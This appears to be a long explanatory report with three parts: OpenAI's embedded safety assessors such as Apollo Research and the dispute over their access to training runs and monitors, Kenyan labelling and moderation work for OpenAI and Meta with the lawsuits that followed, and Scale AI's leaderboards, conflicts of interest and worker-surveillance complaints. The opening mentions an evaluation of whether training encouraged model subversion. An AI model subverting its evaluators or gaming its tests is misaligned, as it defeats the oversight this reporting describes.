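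Whichever account is right, other employees could react in much the same way. OpenAI staff who get a question from Apollo now know that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over information that went to an outside evaluator, and cautious ones will answer narrowly or ask a lawyer first. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing what employees may tell an embedded assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

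Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. He helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he is hardly neutral, but he has more experience than most of how such cases look to employees.

### The dispute over employee-like access

The dismissed researchers were among the first to object to OpenAI's November agreements. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made the commitment publicly, and says nobody had a good answer.

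Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and said that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce also described its own access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the November agreements as a beginning, with protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

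Some caution is reasonable because evaluators may work for several competing developers. But Anthropic faced the same risk a month earlier and dealt with it by excluding a few categories of information and separating its METR team from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI's limits are better suited to a series of separate contracts, which may be a good way to answer four technical questions. This arrangement leaves out checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, which an employee-like assessor could do and which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of such a role.

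The dispute became public in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as writing that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen as saying that the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

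Both descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI's largest run ever contains an enormous amount of material, but it is one stage in the training of one model. Its size doesn't help Apollo find out whether an earlier stage, or a different model, encouraged subversion. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Apollo reached a firm limit or objected to an opening offer.

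Meinke's post is evidence that an embedded evaluator can criticise its host in the middle of an assessment. Chen's response suggests that such criticism strains the relationship, and Apollo still needs OpenAI to agree to whatever it asks for next. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If so, Apollo's terms would at least let it explain why.

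## Kenyan labelling for OpenAI and Meta

Workers in Nairobi helped to build one of the first safeguards in OpenAI's ChatGPT. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail, and Sama's staff labelled them by type of harm. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, made this work public. It drew on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

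### What the labels taught the filter

ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand. OpenAI instead used labelled examples to train a separate model to recognise such text. This kind of filter typically scores each passage for, say, sexual violence, and blocks it if the score is too high. OpenAI built the filter into ChatGPT to check answers before users saw them, and the labels also helped it remove similar text from training data.

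The labelling was safety work because it taught the filter what to block. If the labellers had marked descriptions of abuse as harmless, the filter would have learned to let them through, while marking too much as abuse might have led it to block a survivor's request for help.

The labellers also ran into cases their instructions did not settle. In March 2022 one of them asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if it began with a rape but later described the victim as taking part willingly. Perrigo found no reply in the document, and OpenAI declined to comment. If the researchers never replied, a junior employee of a contractor had to choose the label used to train the filter.

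### From $12.50 an hour to $1.32

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay the company $12.50 an hour for the work. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior labellers, who took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, including a bonus for reading explicit material. The quality analysts who checked their work could take home up to $2. Workers therefore received between 11 and 16 per cent of the hourly price.

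Perrigo also reports Sama's reply that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, or 12 to 30 per cent of the $12.50 hourly price. The company would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It said the price covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of quality analysts and team leaders.

If the price of a labeller's hour also covered the analyst who checked the work, more than 11 per cent went on wages. If one analyst on $2 an hour checked the work of four labellers on $1.32, take-home pay would come to $1.82 per hour billed, or about 15 per cent of the price, with payroll taxes on top. Sama did not disclose its profit, so the rest could have been mostly overheads or mostly profit. The junior labellers' pay was a small part of what OpenAI spent, and doubling it would have raised the bill by about 11 per cent before tax.

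Three employees said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. At 250, a labeller would have had about two minutes for each passage, and some were more than 1,000 words long.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and that pressure to be productive left little time for counselling. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI, which had chosen the material the labellers read, said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty.

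### How the OpenAI contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

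Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early and dismissed employees who it said had failed to vet the request properly. Workers told TIME that their managers instead blamed the cancellation on bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Both could have contributed, since the request and the article came within weeks of each other.

Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the explicit-content bonus, worth about $70 a month, and others lost their jobs. Managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, but the workers replied that they supported their families by doing this work. They had complained about the conditions, but nobody had asked whether they wanted better conditions or an end to the contract.

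### Suing the client as well as the contractor

Sama's work for Facebook was content moderation, which differs from labelling. A moderator decides, often within minutes, whether a user's post breaks the platform's rules and should be removed. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that platforms also use moderators' decisions to train automatic detection systems, so the two jobs overlap. But the main Kenyan lawsuits come from moderators, and even a clear victory for them would not automatically settle a labeller's claim.

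Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. His allegations include human trafficking, irregular pay, poor psychological support and union-busting, according to an overview by Nothias, a researcher at New York University. He alleges in the suit that misleading job advertisements did not warn applicants what they would have to watch. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

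Meta then moved the moderation work to another contractor, Majorel, now part of the French company Teleperformance. About 260 moderators faced redundancy. A group that grew to about 185 sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in March 2023, alleging that the redundancies were a sham and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them.

Meta has argued that Kenyan courts have no power over it because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland and does not trade in Kenya. It also says it never employed the moderators. Their contracts were with Sama, and Sama accepts full responsibility as Motaung's employer. The appeal judgment *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), published by Kenya Law, sets out these arguments and the answers of the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi.

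Mutemi replied that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya, earns money from them and pays the country's digital service tax. On employment, she cited a 2005 Kenyan ruling that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work can't escape liability when a worker is harmed. She also argued that a company can violate the constitutional rights of people it controls even if it has no contract with them. If the court accepts this, the moderators could win against Meta without proving that it employed them.

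### What the courts have decided

The labour court twice refused to remove Meta from the cases in early 2023. In an interim ruling that year, a judge described Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's own software for their work. *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* reports that Justice Byram Ongaya temporarily restored the moderators' jobs and ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care.

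The moderators had trouble getting paid under these orders. A former chief justice tried to mediate, but the talks collapsed in October 2023, and Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. In December a judge found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed an order to pay wages, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals. The judges held that a full trial must decide whether Meta employed the moderators, whether it does business in Kenya and whether the alleged violations happened there. News reports correctly said that Meta could be sued in Kenya, but the court did not find that Meta employed the moderators or was otherwise liable.

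In a separate decision, the court set aside earlier orders about the moderators' working conditions, as NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reported. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* adds that the judges rejected the order suspending the dismissals and keeping salaries paid. The moderators could still go to trial, but they would not receive their wages while they waited.

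The labour court refused Meta's request to suspend the proceedings while it sought an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Mwananchi. Rulings due in February 2026 were late. One petitioner, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family (allAfrica, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, 2026).

In April the court ordered several witnesses, including Meta director Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination. The moderators say her sworn statement wrongly claims that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. The questioning could be decisive, because a company that times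 people's work and has them removed looks much more like an employer than one that buys a finished service.

The moderators' case was before the labour court again on 19 October 2026, more than four years after Motaung filed his suit. The judge had still not ruled on the claims themselves (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026). In another case against Meta and Sama, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

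### Contracts obtained through European law

Some moderators had never received copies of their own contracts, and workers need such documents to prove who was responsible. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five former workers requested them under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Employment contracts contain such data.

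The GDPR can protect people outside Europe if the organisation holding their data is established in Europe. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands. Three of the workers requested their data from Teleperformance and two from Sama. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied instead, but they sent at least some of the data when the workers insisted. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. One of Teleperformance's replies told a worker to use a form, but the link to it was broken.

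Four of the five eventually received a contract or an appointment letter. Teleperformance listed two of them as customer service representatives in its paperwork, though both did some moderation. Sama's main contracts did not mention moderation either, and one description of duties asked the worker to "assist our community" without mentioning disturbing material. A worker with such a contract would find it harder to show that the employer knew about the psychological risk.

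The documents also show that the workers had little job security. One Teleperformance contract lasted three months. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a week, and then for three months. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify.

Two workers also obtained copies of their secrecy agreements with Sama. These cover information about employees and the company's operations, so a worker could risk a lawsuit by discussing hours or performance standards with a union organiser. The duty lasts five years after the job ends, and Sama can ask a court to stop a former worker from speaking. One of OpenAI's contracts for outside researchers, which covers the results of testing unreleased models, ends most confidentiality duties after two years.

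The study covers five workers, too few to show what most contracts contain, and it looks at moderation and customer service rather than AI labelling. All five are officials of the African Content Moderators Union and co-authors of the paper, so they have an interest in the result. But the companies supplied the documents, so the quoted terms are better evidence than memory alone. Requests may also work only for a limited time, since Teleperformance told one worker that it deletes attendance records and performance reviews 12 or 20 months after an employee leaves.

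### Meta's departure in 2026

Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 but continued to label data for Meta, including video from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. On 27 February 2026, Swedish newspapers published accounts from workers who had seen the glasses' users undressing or in other private moments. A night-shift worker, called Grace in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), said that Meta had emptied the work queues by around midnight that day. She also described a hunt for whoever had talked to the journalists.

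Meta then ended the contract, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies on 16 April. Sama had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology sector, said staff got only six days' warning. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards (LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek summary of a Guardian report).

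The Swedish articles probably weren't the only cause. In Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, a labeller identified as Kamau says Sama had already told staff that their one-year contracts would shrink to one or two months from 2026. In PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says the moderators' lawsuits and a poor rating from Fairwork, a research project that scores employers, had already made Sama a "poisoned" partner for Meta. Fairwork gave Sama 5 out of 10 in 2023 and later lowered the score to 3.

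Sama had also told Fairwork that it would make one-year contracts the default or, where possible, match them to the length of a project. The second option makes a labeller's job security depend on the client. Once Meta's commitment became uncertain, a contract of one or two months could have been consistent with Sama's promise.

### A survey during the layoffs

While the layoffs were under way, Joan Kinyua's Data Labelers Association surveyed Kenyan data workers about their pay with WageIndicator, which compares wages across countries. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports the first results, from 57 responses. Respondents were about 27 on average, and most had a university degree.

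Ninety-four per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, after adjustment for hours. Only two in ten men and none of the women reached WageIndicator's "living tariff", which adds costs such as electricity and internet access to basic living expenses. Over the previous month, men had earned about 26,100 shillings from their main platform or employer and women about 21,850.

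The 16 per cent difference between men's and women's pay in the last two figures isn't adjusted for working hours. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, which may explain why men earned more in total even though fewer of them reached the hourly minimum. Women also reported an average of 20 unpaid hours a month, and counting those hours would lower their hourly pay.

The survey's 57 volunteers can't represent all Kenyan labellers. Roughly half were women, so one woman's answer could change a percentage for women by about 3.5 points. People with grievances may have been more willing to respond, and the layoffs probably explain some of the anxiety about the future that nine in ten reported. The survey is more useful as a sign that a labeller can earn the legal minimum and still struggle to pay for the electricity and internet access the job requires.

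### The argument over pay

| Workers | Job | Monthly pay in Kenyan shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labellers at Sama, 2021–22 | Labelling text for OpenAI | 21,000 basic, plus a bonus of about $70 |
| Two workers at Sama | Content moderation | 60,000, including a 20,000 allowance |
| Two workers at Teleperformance | Moderation and other services | 30,000 and 36,000 |
| Kamau at Sama, until April 2026 | Labelling for Meta | 34,327, including a bonus |
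| Survey respondents, 2026 | Data work, mostly for platforms and outsourcing firms | 21,850 (women) and 26,100 (men) on average |

These amounts come from different years, and the survey counts only a person's main source of data work. The amounts still suggest that moderators at Sama earned considerably more than labellers, so it is misleading to use one group's pay to describe the other's.

Employers compare these wages with those of other jobs in Nairobi. Before joining Sama, Kamau earned about 7,000 shillings a month as a security guard, roughly a fifth of his later pay. He says the job let him move into a home of his own. According to Computer Weekly, high unemployment and a large supply of educated young English speakers helped make the city a centre for outsourcing, and many of them have few alternatives.

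Sama has said that it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site. Both statements appear in Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Kenya has no single minimum wage, so Sama's pay claim depends on which minimum is used. It would be true of the moderators in the table if the relevant minimum was 15,000 shillings a month. It can't be true of the OpenAI labellers if the relevant minimum was that of a Nairobi receptionist, then $1.52 an hour, because even the highest wage Sama mentioned, $3.74, was less than two and a half times that.

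Workers' groups prefer to compare the pay with the cost of living, the value of the work and the harm it can do. The Associated Press reports that former moderators described watching videos of murders and child abuse for hours without enough counselling. Kinyua argues that Meta's direct employees are well paid, while its outsourced workers earn very little. A good local wage is a reason for Kamau to take the job, but it doesn't compensate someone who is too ill to work after the job ends.

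### Bargaining with a client who can leave

Employers' best argument about pay is that a labeller may earn five times his previous wage, but that also gives him much more to lose if the client leaves, which helps explain why workers have so little bargaining power. PressAfrik reports that some Sama employees were angry with colleagues they believed had talked to the Swedish journalists, because more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs. Nobody outside Meta can prove that the leak caused the company to leave, but the next worker who sees something alarming will remember the job losses that followed.

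Clients can send data work to many African countries besides Kenya. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 large data-work firms and found operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly serving North American and European clients. The map began with what union members knew about the companies, so it may have missed smaller firms. It also leaves out the informal WhatsApp groups that Chinese buyers use in Kenya. In the study's questionnaire, 81 workers described short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages, which suggests that a client who leaves Nairobi could find similar terms elsewhere.

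A client can send video of a kitchen to labellers almost anywhere, but it needs Swahili speakers to judge a threat in Swahili. This ought to give Swahili-speaking moderators more leverage. In 2023, however, Meta switched from Sama to Majorel without leaving Nairobi, and former Sama moderators say Majorel shut them out. A union that covered only Sama could not have prevented this. The African Content Moderators Union has officials from both Sama and Majorel, which gives it a better chance of making the same demands of each.

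Labellers have won small improvements. The Data Labelers Association points out that CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. But the association still has no part in price negotiations between clients and contractors, and an outsourcing firm that raises wages on its own may lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

The government could set terms for every contractor in Kenya at once. The Oversight Lab has called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Officials have reason to hesitate, because these companies supply jobs the country badly needs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government's eagerness for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's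 side. She was writing about a separate case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray.

Stronger protection doesn't have to cost a client much. If all 1,108 people had earned what Kamau did, three months' severance pay would have cost about 114 million shillings, or less than $900,000. A client could avoid paying this by sending the work to another country, so the rule would work better if several African governments adopted it together.

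## Scale AI as supplier, evaluator and Meta investment

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, has labelled data for most of the large American developers. It also publishes tests that rank their models, and Meta, one of those developers, has owned 49 per cent of Scale since June 2025. Scale also owns Remotasks, a website that pays people by the task to label data, which suddenly shut down in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024.

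### The workforce on Remotasks and Outlier

Tasks on Remotasks are mostly simple, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians and traffic signs. Scale's other platform, Outlier, recruits people with more education to write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct mistakes in subjects such as physics and coding. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes one recruit, a man in Brighton who wanted extra money before starting a doctorate in literature. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), an announcement by the Viennese privacy group noyb. Like other platforms' totals, this figure may include many inactive accounts.

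Scale has repeatedly changed where it buys labour. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing platform workers, most of them in Venezuela. Scale's Remotasks platform ended its hourly programme there in 2021 and left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in 2024. Scale attributed the 2024 closures to stricter security and said it had given three weeks' notice. It later admitted that the Kenyan workers had never received the notice because of operational errors.

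Remotasks was still operating in Cameroon in late 2026. la diaria's *El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún* (2026) follows Boris, a student in Yaoundé who labels street scenes at night in an internet café with its own generator. He earns perhaps 500 CFA francs for four hours of work, or about 19 euro cents an hour.

Scale told SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, that safeguards keep Remotasks workers' earnings at or above the local minimum wage (reported by Silva in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*). At Boris's rate, a full-time month of 173 hours would bring in about 21,600 francs, roughly half of Cameroon's lowest statutory minimum of 41,875. His figure is one person's estimate, and Scale's calculation may leave out the time between tasks. Workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars have also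 reported earning less than the legal minimum.

Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for Swahili work in Tanzania and $7.50 for Tagalog work in the Philippines. These are maximum rates for different jobs, so they don't show how much less Outlier pays for the same work in a poorer country. But Outlier does pay local rates, and taz's *Ausbeutung in der Tech-Branche* found that the differences have created a black market in which people in low-income countries buy accounts registered in richer ones.

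A specialist on Outlier has little more job security than Boris. Outlier's terms let it withhold pay during an investigation and close an account without notice and for any reason. Posada found the same wording in Remotasks' 2021 terms.

The advertised rate also covers only the minutes a person spends on a task. Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, reports on interviews that the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works held with 35 European Outlier workers. Outlier shows each batch of tasks to several workers at once, gives each task to the first person who clicks on it, and doesn't pay for waiting. Tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes, and anyone who overran lost half the pay. Suppose a worker on $30 an hour waits half an hour for each 20-minute task. She earns $10 every 50 minutes, or $12 an hour, and $6 an hour if she always overruns slightly.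 Recruitment advertisements had promised $30 to $40 an hour, but the interviewees averaged about €1,200 a month, about 30 per cent below the cost of living.

Scale says contributors choose when and how much they work. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab for two years, disagrees: "You work when the platform wants you to." The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* also quotes him on bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even without sleeping, a contributor would have to finish a task about every seven minutes, which would be possible only if the tasks were very short.

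Some contractors object to the work itself. Eastern Eye's *AI training under scrutiny as workers flag data scraping and ethical concerns* reports that some tasks involved scraping social media and handling sensitive material.

In California, Scale and several other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Up to $4.2 million would go to the lawyers. The judge had not given final approval by 17 November 2026.

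### Leaderboards, an exam and a government agreement

Scale's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab began publishing leaderboards in May 2024. Each one ranks models on a type of task, such as coding or following complicated instructions. Scale kept the questions private because a developer that has seen them can train its model on them, deliberately or not, which raises the score without making the model more capable. A developer can still record private questions when the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, so Scale said it would restrict entries from developers that could have done this.

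Outsiders can't check Scale's test questions, so they have to trust Scale to write fair ones, score the answers evenly and keep the questions secret. Scale already had a conflict of interest before Meta bought its stake, because it sold training data to the companies it ranked. A customer whose model did badly at coding might buy more coding data, and Scale would know best which data would raise the score.

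Scale built a much more open test with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the test's questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers kept only questions that the models failed. Expert reviewers then checked the remaining questions.

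The organisers threw out questions that the models used for filtering could answer, so an equally capable model that took no part in the filtering would probably score higher than those models. Developers who know this can allow for it when they compare scores.

The final version has 2,500 public questions, most with short answers that leave the grader little discretion. The organisers hold back other questions to detect memorisation. Because the 2,500 questions are public, outside researchers can find mistakes in them, which nobody outside Scale could do for a private leaderboard. In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers it examined.

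In February 2025 Scale announced that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had chosen it as its first approved third-party evaluator. The two would develop tests together, including for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could volunteer to have Scale run the tests, then decide whether to share the results with the institute and its foreign counterparts. The agreement offered smaller developers a way to get tested and meant the government didn't have to run every test itself.

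It is unclear whether the agreement remained in force after the institute changed its name in June 2025, the same month Meta bought its stake in Scale AI. Even if it did, a competitor of Meta would have to give an unreleased model to a company that Meta partly owns.

### The deal and the departures

Meta was already a customer and minor shareholder of Scale. It had joined Amazon, Nvidia and others in a May 2024 investment that valued Scale at $13.8 billion. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for $14.3 billion, although *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) gives the price as $14.8 billion. The lower price implies that Scale was worth about $29 billion, more than twice its May 2024 valuation.

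Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). That kept the purchase out of automatic merger review in the United States, which generally applies to voting shares. SOMO asked antitrust regulators to block the deal anyway. American public-interest groups called it a "de facto vertical merger", meaning Meta was in effect buying its own supplier.

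Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta to lead its AI work, and Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, replaced him. Google, Scale's largest customer, soon decided to leave. It had brought in about $150 million, or roughly 20 per cent of Scale's income. Silva writes that Google reportedly wanted to keep its strategy, priorities and data from Meta.

In the same month, OpenAI confirmed that it was also ending its work with Scale. It said it had started winding the relationship down months before the deal, and that Scale supplied only a small part of its data. Meta's purchase therefore explains Google's departure better than it explains OpenAI's.

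In July Scale cut 14 per cent of its staff, about 200 people, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Silva links the cuts to the loss of customers, while Droege told employees that Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. Both explanations could be right, because a firm that has hired for rapid growth suffers more when its largest customer leaves.

Scale told SOMO there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities". The layoff figures can't show whether that is true, because they don't cover people on Remotasks and Outlier. When a project ends, these people stop receiving tasks, so Scale doesn't need to dismiss them.

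### What labelling instructions reveal

Labelling instructions are valuable to a developer's competitors because they describe a model the developer wants but doesn't have yet. Suppose a developer orders 40,000 graded answers about Spanish insurance contracts, for delivery by the end of March.

The subject and language of a labelling order suggest which product the developer is planning. The sample mistakes in the instructions show where its current model fails. The scoring rubric shows how the developer wants its next model to behave, which its researchers may have spent months working out. The size of the order indicates how much the project matters, and the deadline gives a rough date for training. If the answers come from an unreleased model, anyone who reads them can also judge how good that model is.

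A competitor could use all this without copying any labels, for example by launching its own insurance product first or adopting the rubric. The information could also reach the competitor without anyone sending a file, because a manager who handled the order and then goes to work there can't easily forget it.

That month, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some described weaknesses in Google's chatbot that the labellers were helping to fix. Scale then disabled public sharing.

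Google could also leave fairly cheaply, because it had plenty of other suppliers. SOMO's research connects it with 15 data-work companies.

### The conflict of interest

Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so it can't use them to choose Scale's directors. That limits Meta's formal control, but Google was worried about information. Sina Finance reported in December 2026 that Wang is Scale's chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) also gives his Meta title. A chairman would normally learn about large contracts and why customers had left, unless the board agreed to withhold this from him.

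When the deal was announced, Scale promised to keep protecting customers' data, and it later told SOMO that it "remains an independent company". Customers can't easily verify either assurance, but they could reasonably ask Scale to exclude Wang from any board discussion of Meta's competitors and to let an outside auditor check who had opened their files.

The leaderboards face two risks. Someone could show Meta the private questions, which would let Meta train for the test. Or Scale's staff might choose tasks that suit Meta's models without being asked, because Meta matters so much to Scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* is safer from both risks because most of its questions are public and other groups can run it.

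Rankings alone would rarely expose either problem. If a Meta model rose from eighth place to third, the cause could be a leak or Meta's heavy spending on AI since 2025. Comparing results on Scale's private tests with results on similar tests from an unrelated evaluator would be more informative. If Meta's models led by ten points on Scale's tests but had no lead on the others, Scale would need to explain the difference. Meta's stake is a good reason to make that comparison, but it isn't evidence that anyone has altered a score. Scale could remove much of the doubt by having an outside body keep the private questions and run the tests on Meta's models.

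### Scale at the end of 2026

Scale has changed its management again. Francis deSouza became chief executive on 10 August 2026, and Paul Vogel, formerly of Spotify, will take over as finance chief in January 2027. Sina Finance names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US defence department as Scale customers. None of the other three competes with Meta in building frontier models.

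Government work has become more important to Scale. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the maximum it can spend under its agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million, Rijo reports. Actual orders may be much smaller.

In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs in its frontier data team, which works for the large AI laboratories. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to serve its customers better. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) includes OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team serves, and noyb also lists them as customers. Both reportedly stopped working with Scale in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with these lists. Some smaller contracts may have continued or resumed, or the lists may be out of date, since noyb's relies largely on press articles.

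Scale's latest confirmed valuation, $29 billion, comes from the Meta deal, which predates Google's exit. If more of Meta's competitors leave, Scale will hold fewer of their secrets. But its conflict of interest in testing will get worse, because its leaderboards will compare the models of Meta, its largest shareholder, with those of former customers.

### The noyb complaints

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. No regulator has ruled on the allegations. Each complaint concerns one Outlier worker, and Rijo describes the same three grievances in all five.

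The first allegation is that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Carrer puts the number of tracking tools in DiPLab's own report at 16. According to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*, some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and noyb alleges that these companies receive workers' IP addresses, contact details and data useful for targeted advertising.

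Second, workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification firm. The complaints call these checks invasive and say Outlier repeats them without explanation, in breach of EU rules on biometric data.

The third grievance is that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and allegedly got no answer. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond. By contrast, the former Sama and Teleperformance workers in Kenya received some of their data once they insisted.

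Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. It says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. Some projects use a separate tool that records time and screen activity, but workers opt in and switch it on themselves. Scale also says it doesn't sell workers' data to third parties or use it to train customers' models.

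Scale has a good reason to check identities. Its customers pay for particular expertise, and because accounts are traded, the person doing the work may not be the person Scale approved. Posada also describes a 13-year-old Venezuelan boy who earned 18 cents labelling images after finding Remotasks and a similar site, Hive. But Scale creates much of the demand for foreign accounts by setting pay by country. Fraud prevention also doesn't explain why an advertising tracker would need to run on a page where workers rank chatbot answers. The denial about selling data doesn't address that complaint, because a company can let a tracker collect information without selling it.

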